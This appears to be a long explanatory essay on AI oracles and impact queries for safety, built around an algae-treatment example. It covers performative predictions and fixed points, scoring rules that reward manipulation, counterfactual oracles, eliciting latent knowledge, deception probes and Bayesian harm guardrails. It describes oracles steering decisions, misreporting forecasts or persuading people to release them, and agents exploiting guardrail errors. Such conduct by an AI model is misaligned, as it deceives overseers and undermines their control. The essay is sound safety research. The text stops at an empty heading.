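Within the 30 days, the difficulty is the number of possible outcomes. A hundred yes-or-no variables divide the future into 2^100 cells, or about 10^30. Reading out the probability of each cell, at a billion cells a second, would take about 40 trillion years. The much longer list that Armstrong and Levinstein want would give far more cells than there are particles in the reachable universe. They regard this as an advantage in a penalty, because an AI would have to satisfy all the constraints at once, but it also means that nobody can ask an oracle for the full distribution.

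The oracle could instead simulate many possible futures and count how often each outcome occurs. The typical error of such an estimate, called its standard error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true probability according to the oracle's model and *n* is the number of simulations. For a probability near one half, a standard error of 0.0001 requires 0.25/0.0001², or 25 million simulations. The baseline needs another 25 million. If each simulated month took one second of computing, the whole job would take one computer about 19 months or 1,000 computers 14 hours. If each took an hour, a single computer would need 5,700 years.

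Rough answers take much less computation. With 1,000 simulations of each world, the oracle could estimate the 15-point rise in the risk of a fish die-off with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Rare disasters take more simulations, because estimating a small probability *p* to within a tenth of its value requires about 100/*p* of them. A one-in-a-billion risk would need about 100 billion. The oracle can save some computation by using the same weather in the treated and untreated versions of each simulation, so that chance differences don't hide the effect of the treatment. This helps less once chaotic effects have made the two versions diverge.

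However, simulation doesn't make the whole distribution available. If the possible futures are spread over 10^30 cells, 25 million simulations will almost never hit the same cell twice. The treated and untreated samples would share almost no cells even if the treatment did nothing, so a measure that added up the differences would be at its maximum. The oracle therefore has to report on single variables or small groups of them. A hundred variables form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is too many for a person to read, though a computer can check them all.

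Running more simulations also does not correct a wrong model. An oracle with the wrong rate for the bacteria could run 25 million simulations and report a very precise 25% chance of a die-off that is almost certain.

### Variables that lose their meaning

A better model can correct the rate, but it may also change what the variables refer to. Suppose the authority lists "algae" as a single number, and the oracle learns that the lake contains a harmless kind and a poisonous kind, and that the chemical kills mainly the harmless kind. The total still drops sharply, but the tap water may be getting worse. Somebody has to decide whether the authority meant all algae or only the poisonous kind.

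Naiff and Goel apply Armstrong's term "model splintering" to the concept of impact. A concept splinters when a more detailed model divides it into several parts and the old definition doesn't determine which of them to use. A more extreme case is a measure that adds up how far an action moves each atom. If the system adopted a physics that described the world only in terms of quarks, the measure might have no atoms to add up and give every action an impact of zero.

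Such an upheaval is called an ontological crisis, and Naiff and Goel point out that people have them too. Someone who loses their religious faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as very serious, although the act itself has not changed. In 2023, they found little research on how impact measures respond to changes in a world model, a question they considered as important as the choice of a baseline or a deviation measure.

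Armstrong and Levinstein's variables avoid part of the problem because they need no exact meaning. The closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange can be the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the AI can still compare the noise with and without its action. This is enough for a penalty, which only has to detect that something changed, but people who read an impact report need to know what changed. If an electronic fish counter is likely to show zero after treatment, that could be because the fish would die or because the chemical would damage the counter.

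Some variables keep their meaning better than others when theories change. Physicists changed their account of heat completely when they began to explain it as the motion of molecules, but the temperature of a lake still meant much the same thing, partly because people could measure it in many independent ways. "Healthy lake" is less robust, because a lake can seem healthy judged by its oxygen but unhealthy judged by its fish or plants.

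Naiff and Goel suggest waiting until a system has a world model, then using people's ratings of different outcomes to train it to judge impact. A separate program could learn these ratings so that the training would not alter the world model. The concept of impact would then fit the world model at that point, so people would have to check the ratings again if the model later changed.

### Human values in the list

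The ratings would also supply human values, which an oracle couldn't derive from physics alone. To rank the death of everyone on Earth as a larger impact than a shift in the planets' orbits, someone has to put human lives on the list and either leave out the orbits a billion years from now or give them very little weight.

The oracle would still need less information about values than a system that decides what to do. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event. Naiff and Goel suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone, by taking the highest rating anyone gives it. A list can also include things that matter only as signs of something else. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would change much that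 they do care about.

At the lake, anglers, swimmers and parents could each add what they care about without agreeing on whether to use the chemical. But among enough people, somebody will regard almost any change as important. If one resident rates the death of algae as a catastrophe and the highest rating is used, every treatment would count as a catastrophe. The authority would then have to decide whose ratings to count, or show the ratings separately.

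### Predicting what software will do

An oracle has to predict what some computer programs will do, such as the dosing systems or an AI that somebody plans to release. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

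Suppose an algorithm called Harm could always tell whether a program harms people. For any program *T* with input *I*, running on a computer that can't affect the outside world, we could build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

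Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent system will be contained, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They accept that engineers can prove the safety of restricted kinds of software, such as programs for train scheduling, but think these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. However, the theorem only rules out a single checker that is right about every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check.

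One of their examples is the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can find it for every size, but mathematicians can find it for some sizes. In 2016, they knew the answer only for machines with up to four internal states. The best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to analyze about 40 others. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that this machine is the five-state busy beaver.

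A time limit removes the obstacle in the proof. If the query covers 30 days, the oracle can run a program for as many steps as the program could take in 30 days and see whether harm occurs, even if the program would never stop. But no shortcut works for every program, so the oracle may have to do as much computing as the program itself. If the program is an AI as large as the oracle, simulating it in 25 million possible futures could take 25 million times as much computing as running it once.

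In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for AI systems that always stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops because it performs a fixed amount of calculation. If its input has *L* bits, someone could check all 2^*L* inputs, but for only 100 bits that is again about 10^30. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to judge each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. An impact query also avoids checking every input, because it concerns one action in one situation, but someone still has to define what is unacceptable.

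Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a check of one finite system does not cover whatever the system becomes after it rewrites its own code, and that no algorithm can check a safety property across finite systems of every size. A query with a 30-day limit needs neither guarantee, since it covers only the rewriting that happens in that time. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a single finite system can be extremely hard to check in the worst case. Chess has about 10^44 positions by his figure, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need more than 10^27 years to examine them all.

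These results apply to an oracle whose answers must always be right. An oracle that reports a 3% chance of harm can base its estimate on a sample of simulations and the behavior of similar programs, and no theorem prevents such estimates from being good in most cases. They are least reliable for a program that behaves well in almost every situation but does harm in one that the sample happens to miss. The oracle could also answer "don't know" when it can't find a proof of safety in the time available. If the authority treated that answer as a warning, it would avoid relying on a guess but would also have to give up some harmless plans.

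## Whether the answer would be honest and stay true

Even an oracle with an excellent model of the lake and the town could mislead the authority. Publishing its answer may change what happens, and the rule for scoring its answers may reward it for steering a decision. Training may also teach it to report what people would believe instead of what its world model implies.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

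A self-affecting prediction, also called a performative prediction, changes the outcome it predicts once people hear it. Suppose the waterworks has to take in less water during the treatment, and the authority asks the oracle how likely a water shortage is. If nobody hears a forecast, the probability is 10%. If the authority announces a probability *p*, residents fill bathtubs and buckets, and the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

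An oracle that predicts as if nobody will hear it answers 10%. Once the authority announces this, the true probability is 18%. Announcing 18% instead would raise it to 24.4%, and further corrections would approach 50%. Only an announcement of 50% is still accurate after people react to it, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Researchers call such an answer a fixed point. Announcing it makes the risk five times what it would have been if the authority had said nothing.

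Warnings can also reduce a risk. If residents respond to a forecast of *p* by saving water, so that the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5*p*, an oracle that ignores the effect of its answer says 60%, and the risk falls to 30%. The self-consistent answer is 40%, because the risk is still 40% after residents respond to it.

A fixed point always exists if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast, but it may not exist if the response jumps. Suppose a water shortage is certain unless the council bans garden watering, which it does whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is above 50%. A forecast above 50% is wrong because the ban prevents the shortage, and any other forecast is wrong because the shortage happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for a forecast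 of Covid-19 cases that determines whether a government imposes social distancing.

There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability *p* of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the true probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

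Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The AI therefore influences whether the bank has a run, even if it only gives accurate answers.

### Why a good score can reward a false forecast

People usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting your real probability gives the best expected score. A common one is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If you announce *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

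(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the error in the forecast. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster can change it only through announcements that affect the event.

In the bathtub example, announcing the accurate 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. Announcing 0% makes the true probability 10%, and announcing 100% makes it 90%. Either false forecast has an expected penalty of only 0.10, so an oracle optimizing its score would choose one of them. In the bank example, the best score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes its true probability 94.6%. The distortion is smaller when warnings work. The best report is then 42.5%, which makes the true probability 38.75%.

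Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some response by the audience, even when there is only one fixed point. They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

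For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as people like, but an error near one probability might then matter millions of times more than the same error near another. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. This limit matters for impact queries, which usually have many more than three outcomes.

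Another method changes how the oracle learns. At each step, the oracle treats the outcome of its last announcement as fixed and moves its forecast towards that outcome, as in the corrections from 10% to 18% to 24.4%. This leads to a fixed point without rewarding the oracle for choosing a convenient one. The starting forecast determines which fixed point it reaches. In the bank example, starting below 60% leads to 10%, and starting above 60% leads to 90%.

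### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. They make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that it would give that answer if doing so paid. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The authority asks a question, and the oracle writes its answer.
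2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, with a small probability such as 1%.
3. If the device hides it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
4. If the device does not hide it, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the outcome, *o* is the answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The oracle gets the most reward by giving the average value of *F* in the cases where nobody reads its answer. It gets no reward for persuading people to release the oracle, because the reward is zero whenever they can read the answer.

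*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the counterfactual oracle with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to influence something if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the oracle has both a means and a reason to influence the world. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once. When people read its answer, no arrows lead to the reward, and when the answer stays hidden, no arrow leads from it to the world.

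*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system trained only on old records also has no arrow from its answer to the world, since its answers can't change the past. The arrow returns if people retrain the system on events that happened after they acted on its forecasts. For example, an oracle might be retrained on last year's shortages, some of which its own warnings caused.

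### What it costs to ignore the reader

A counterfactual oracle in the bathtub example answers 10%, although the true probability after publication is 18%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

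Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the question. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. A counterfactual answer of 60% tells the town its risk if it does nothing, and if warnings work, the risk then falls to 30%. For an impact query, the counterfactual answer separates the effect of the chemical from the effect of the report. But it is incomplete because it leaves out the bottled water that residents buy after reading the report.

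Training is also slow. If the authority asks one question a week and hides 1% of the answers, the oracle gets a score about once every two years. When an answer stays hidden, the authority has to act without it, and the oracle can learn about a treatment only if the authority sometimes uses that treatment without advice. Holtman's version avoids this by hiding the answer only inside the oracle's model, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle then has to use other evidence, such as times when it answered unrelated questions, to work out how people behave without its advice.

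The method also fails if people can get the answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the device hides the first one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, show how this could happen unintentionally. Two companies each have a counterfactual oracle and ask about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if its own forecast were hidden, but accounts for people reading the other's.

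In the bathtub example, each oracle would answer 0.1 + 0.8 times the other's forecast. The only consistent pair of answers is 50% and 50%, so the problem of self-affecting forecasts returns. A single oracle can have the same problem if people rephrase a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again. The oracle could instead predict what would happen in a world where nobody can build oracles, but Rubi and Johannes say that no one knows how to train it to do so.

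### Short answers, and answers that allow for their own effects

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People do read the answer, but a single word is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. The oracle's reward must depend only on the present answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers. Splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that choose from 32 each carries a similar risk, because two harmless halves could combine into a dangerous answer. To avoid this, people must finish scoring the first oracle before running the second.

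The list can be longer if people know that its entries are safe. The oracle could choose one of 20 treatment schedules, and the authority could score that choice by also trying a random schedule on a similar lake. A report on impact is much harder to fit into a short list, because there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose and rank ten variables out of 1,000. The oracle would need about 100 bits to identify one such ranking.

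A short answer can still affect the outcome. If residents treat "yes" as a 100% chance of a shortage and "no" as 0%, either answer will be right 90% of the time, so the oracle is choosing whether the town has a shortage. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it. "Which of these schedules clears the lake fastest?" probably qualifies, because announcing the answer wouldn't change how quickly each schedule clears the algae.

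Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, let the oracle take its audience into account without rewarding it for influencing them. As part of a larger design called Scientist AI, they treat the release of an answer as an intervention. The system estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and a released answer *q* should satisfy

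*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(announce *q*))

where *Q* is the system's estimated probability of the event *y* given the information *x*. In the bathtub example, the only such answer is 50%. If there are several, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can inspect. If there are none, it can release the answer that comes closest. Nobody trains the predictor on the effects of its own released answers, so it gets no reward for making the world more predictable.

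This makes the choice between a calm bank and a bank run explicit, so somebody has to take responsibility for it. It also depends on a good model of the audience. If residents react less than the system expects, and the true probability is 0.1 + 0.6*p*, an announcement of 50% will be ten points too high. The authority would learn more from seeing both the 10% risk if it says nothing and the 50% risk if it publishes the self-consistent forecast. Publishing is itself an action, and in this example it raises the risk by 40 points.

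### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

An impact query removes some of the difficulty by asking what will happen under each action. In the garden-watering example, the oracle can say that a shortage is certain without a ban and impossible with one, and both statements stay true whatever the council does. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts like these stay true if they affect the outcome only through the condition they mention. In the lake example, the report also affects residents directly, so the query has to specify both whether the authority uses the chemical and whether it publishes the report.

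But the authority can only check the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose treatment A has a 50% chance of clearing the lake, treatment B has a 25% chance, and the authority uses whichever has the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment used | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

The oracle gets a better score by lying about treatment A, because the authority then chooses treatment B, which is less likely to work but has a more predictable result. Nobody tests the false forecast, because nobody uses A, and everything the authority can check is accurate. Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which began the formal study of the problem.

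Othman and Sandholm considered a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that if a scoring rule treats all actions alike and gives honest reports the highest possible score, a report that is inaccurate about the action taken can score just as well. Later researchers avoided this result by changing how the decision is made, how the forecaster is rewarded or how many forecasters there are.

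### Choosing at random

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows when experts do best by revealing their real beliefs about every action. The decision maker must give each action some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that the expert's score is then an ordinary proper score divided by the probability the decision maker gave to the action taken.

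Suppose the authority uses the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. It divides the oracle's penalty by the probability of using that treatment, so the penalty for the less favoured treatment is multiplied by ten. The oracle's expected penalty is then the sum of the penalties for both treatments, whichever one it recommends. Honest forecasts give an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and lying about A gives 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53, so the oracle no longer gains by lying.

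The same method works in a decision market, where several experts take turns revising a shared forecast before the decision. But it suits impact queries badly, because people ask about impact to avoid dangerous plans, and this method requires them to carry out some of those plans. Draining the lake one time in a hundred would be unacceptable. If the authority reduced the chance to one in a million, it would have to multiply the penalty by a million and would almost never have a result to score.

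### Rewarding the result

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer took a different approach in 2020, rewarding the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. If the oracle earns 1 when the lake clears and 0 otherwise, it gets 0.5 on average when the authority uses A and 0.25 when it uses B, so it has a reason to recommend A. But the oracle would earn just as much if it reported false probabilities, such as 99% for A and 1% for B.

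Boeken and colleagues correct part of this by adding a small reward for accuracy. If the authority knows that the two treatments differ by more than 20 points, it can set the reward at 1 for a clear lake plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty). An honest forecast then earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, compared with 0.60 for exaggerating A's chance to 99% and 0.41 for steering the authority to B. The forecast for the rejected treatment can still be wrong, as long as it does not change the choice.

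These rewards work only if people can write down everything they want from the result. An oracle that earns a point for a clear lake has a reason to recommend the triple dose and leave out its effect on the fish. It also has a stake in what happens, which the oracle proposal was meant to avoid. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that make honesty worthwhile for an expert who already has a stake, such as a consultant who also sells the chemical. These rules are more practical for a consultant, whose interest is easy to see, than for an AI whose goals nobody has been able to read.

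*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes how people can score a recommendation even if they ignore it. They need to learn some fact that the advice did not affect and that determines how good each action would have been. If an oracle recommends how much water to store before a dry month, the authority can wait for the rainfall figures and calculate how every storage plan would have done. It has no such way to calculate what a chemical would have done to the lake if it never added the chemical.

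### More cases or more oracles

Steering pays because the Brier penalty includes the unpredictability of the event. Boeken and colleagues therefore estimate the error alone, using several cases in which people took the same action. For a yes-or-no outcome, the estimate for one action is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1)

where *f* is the forecast, *n* is the number of cases and *p̂* is the share in which the event happened. If the oracle forecasts a 25% risk of a fish die-off and 8 of 20 treated lakes have one, the estimate is 0.0225 − 0.0126 = 0.0099. An oracle scored in this way gains nothing by pushing people towards predictable actions. It also loses nothing by lying about an action that nobody takes, and the method can't score an action that people take only once.

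*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition instead. Two oracles make forecasts for every action, and each one's reward is its own score minus the other's. If one steers the authority towards the more predictable treatment, both have an easier outcome to predict, and the difference between their scores does not change. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to influence the choice, so the authority can always take the action it prefers and never has to choose at random. In toy-environment experiments, training with this reward made forecasts more accurate and could eliminate manipulation the oracles had learned earlier.

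Of these methods, competition seems to suit impact queries best, because nobody has to carry out a dangerous plan. Its weakness is that the two oracles may have the same gaps. If both leave out the lake bed, neither can gain an advantage by reporting the harm.

A forecast can also be honest but about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to install a software update. Treating "meets target" and "exceeds target" as one outcome doesn't change the manager's decision, but treating "minor failure" and "major failure" as one does. The paper uses joint scoring to address which outcomes to report. Here too, the manager sees the result of only one action, so they can't tell whether the report left out something important about the action not taken.

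### What the oracle knows and what people would believe

Every scoring rule needs a person or instrument to record what happened. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described what can go wrong if that record is false. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it has worked out but does not show in its ordinary outputs.

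The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. An AI receives the camera images and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in its place. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations, but the video would still appear to show the diamond, so people would approve the plan.

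People could therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on examples in which they knew the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these examples. A direct translator reports what the AI's world model implies about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when people need the reporter.

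Suppose the chemical leaves a film on the lake's oxygen sensor, so the sensor keeps showing a healthy 8 milligrams per litre while the real level falls to 2. The direct translator's answer would be that the fish will die, while the human simulator's would be that the oxygen level is fine. A counterfactual oracle could make the same mistake as the human simulator, because its automatic scoring system would get the outcome from the sensor and reward a forecast of 8.

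More training examples don't necessarily help. If people label 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters score 100%. If the evidence fools them in 1% of the cases, the human simulator still scores 100% and the direct translator scores 99%, so the training favours the wrong one. Better sensors and more careful experts would reduce errors, but the simulator could imitate those experts too, and it would still be wrong whenever they were.

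People also can't assume that the direct translator is simpler and that training will therefore find it. Simulating a person is complicated, but translating could be even more complicated if the AI's world model divides up the world in ways that don't match human concepts.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Some experiments test whether current language models contain information that contradicts their answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for the correct answers. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false statements, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75%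 on questions harder than those used to train it.

The harder questions matter most here, because people would train a probe on cases they can check and use it on cases they can't. The result suggests that some, but not all, of what a probe learns carries over to harder questions. But the errors were artificial, and the researchers knew all the right answers.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested a probe on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, but they still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. If ten answers in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe with these rates would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 100 honest ones. A person could check 110 answers about office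 work, but checking that many about the distant effects of a chemical would bring back the original difficulty.

A deception probe is also meant to detect when a model's answers contradict its own knowledge. It might miss a human simulator, which has learned to answer a different question from the one people think they are asking.

Bengio and colleagues try to keep the two questions apart in the training data. Their system would store most text as a record that somebody said something, such as "the regulator said that the water is safe". "The water is safe" would be a separate statement whose truth the system has to estimate. The authority could then ask whether the water is safe, rather than what a regulator would say. The system would also have to express its reasons as statements in ordinary language, and training would penalize sets of statements whose probabilities were inconsistent.

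Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for sorting the data this way but give no finished algorithm. They acknowledge that the design solves only part of the problem. The system might represent something that it can't put into words. If its world model contained a change in the lake bed that people have no concept of, the authority could ask about oxygen, fish and poison, get an honest answer to each, and still not learn about the change.

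## Estimating the probability of harm for each action

The authority could ask how likely an action is to cause a named harm, and researchers have worked out this question in more mathematical detail than any other it could ask. They have proved upper limits on the probability of harm that hold even when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They propose using those limits in a guardrail, which blocks an action when its predicted harm exceeds a threshold.

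### World model, specification and verifier

The harm query belongs to a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

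At the lake, the world model could be a set of equations for the chemical, the oxygen and the fish. The specification could require that the tap water have less than a 1% chance of becoming toxic within a year. An untrusted AI could search for a proof that a treatment plan meets this limit, because a small, trusted program can check a proof with much less computation than it takes to find one. However, as with a mathematical oracle's answers, the proof's reliability depends on how accurately the equations describe the lake.

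Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, notes that the approach doesn't need to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge but does need to solve the problem of ontology. People can read an explicit world model, so they don't have to extract what a neural network has learned. They still have to choose concepts that describe the world correctly, and a better theory can split a concept such as "algae" into several.

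ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this approach since 2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions.

Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to have many of the necessary abilities soon. The agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers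 has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

Dalrymple had in mind, among other projects, a provably correct firewall for the connections that control power grids and water systems. Software suits this method because people can write down exactly what a program should do and prove that its code does it, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a lake. Even so, one of Ammann's example specifications is close to an impact query. It sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to a world in which the system does nothing.

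### A committee of theories

If people can't write down one correct world model, they can assign probabilities to many possible ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a verifier for this situation. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, so people can use any definition of harm that gives a yes-or-no answer.

They compare the theories to a committee of wise people who disagree about the world, although all their theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, a correct member in the minority may be outvoted. If it always uses the highest estimate, the true risk can't be higher, but a single member with a far-fetched theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take into account how plausible each theory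 is after the data have come in:

*P*(τ | *D*) ∝ *P*(τ) × *P*(*D* | τ)

Here τ is a theory and *D* is the data. *P*(τ) is the theory's prior, its probability before we see the data, and *P*(τ | *D*) is its posterior.

Suppose there are three theories about the chemical, each with a prior of 1/3: it breaks down within days, it lasts for months in cold water, or it collects in the lake bed and leaks out later. If the authority's measurements had probabilities of 12%, 6% and 2% under these theories, their posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each theory also gives a probability that treatment will make the tap water toxic.

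| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks down quickly | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Lasts in cold water | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Collects in the lake bed | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to the average probability of harm, 0.061. A guardrail that compared this average with a 10% threshold would therefore allow the treatment, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that the real risk is 40%.

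Bengio and colleagues' first limit uses the theory with the largest product in the last column. That is the lake-bed theory, so the limit is 0.40 and the guardrail blocks the treatment. They prove that this limit is eventually at least as high as the true probability if the observations are independent and all come from the same source. With enough such data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any other theory with a larger product must predict more harm than the true theory does.

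The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed, which can be large when theories make similar predictions. Suppose the true theory predicts that 10% of water samples contain the chemical, and a rival theory predicts 5%. Starting from even odds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the true theory takes about 220 samples on average.

The true theory must also be among those considered. Suppose the real chance of rain is 50% each day, but the only theories available say 40% and 60%. The posterior will then swing forever between near-certainty in the 40% theory and near-certainty in the 60% theory.

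### When observations depend on each other

Observations of a real lake are not independent, because today's algae depend on yesterday's and the authority's own decisions determine which doses it observes. Under these conditions, the true theory may never have the highest posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

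They explain this with a share price. 1 divided by the true theory's posterior behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a share can have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, because otherwise people could expect to profit by buying it and selling if it reached that price. If the true theory's prior is 1/3, its posterior therefore has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1/60.

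One way to use this result is to divide the largest product in the table by δ times the prior of the true theory. With a δ of 0.05, this gives an upper limit of 0.040 × 60, or 2.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The better method is to discard very improbable theories and use the highest estimate among the rest. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, the ratio of a theory's posterior to this combined posterior is 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the first theory, 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for the second and 0.1/1 = 0.1 for the third.

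| α | Theories kept | Cautious limit on harm | Guaranteed chance that the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 0.01 | None |
| 0.2 | First and second | 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.05 | All three | 0.40 | 85% |

The last column follows from a theorem that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, that theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below 1/60, or about 0.017. The authority doesn't know which theory is true, so in general it would have to choose α using the smallest prior it thinks the true theory might have.

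If the true theory is in the set, the limit is correct for every action at every time, so a program gets no extra chance of having a dangerous plan approved by submitting 10,000 plans. However, this guarantee requires exact posteriors. In practice a neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### The exploding bandit

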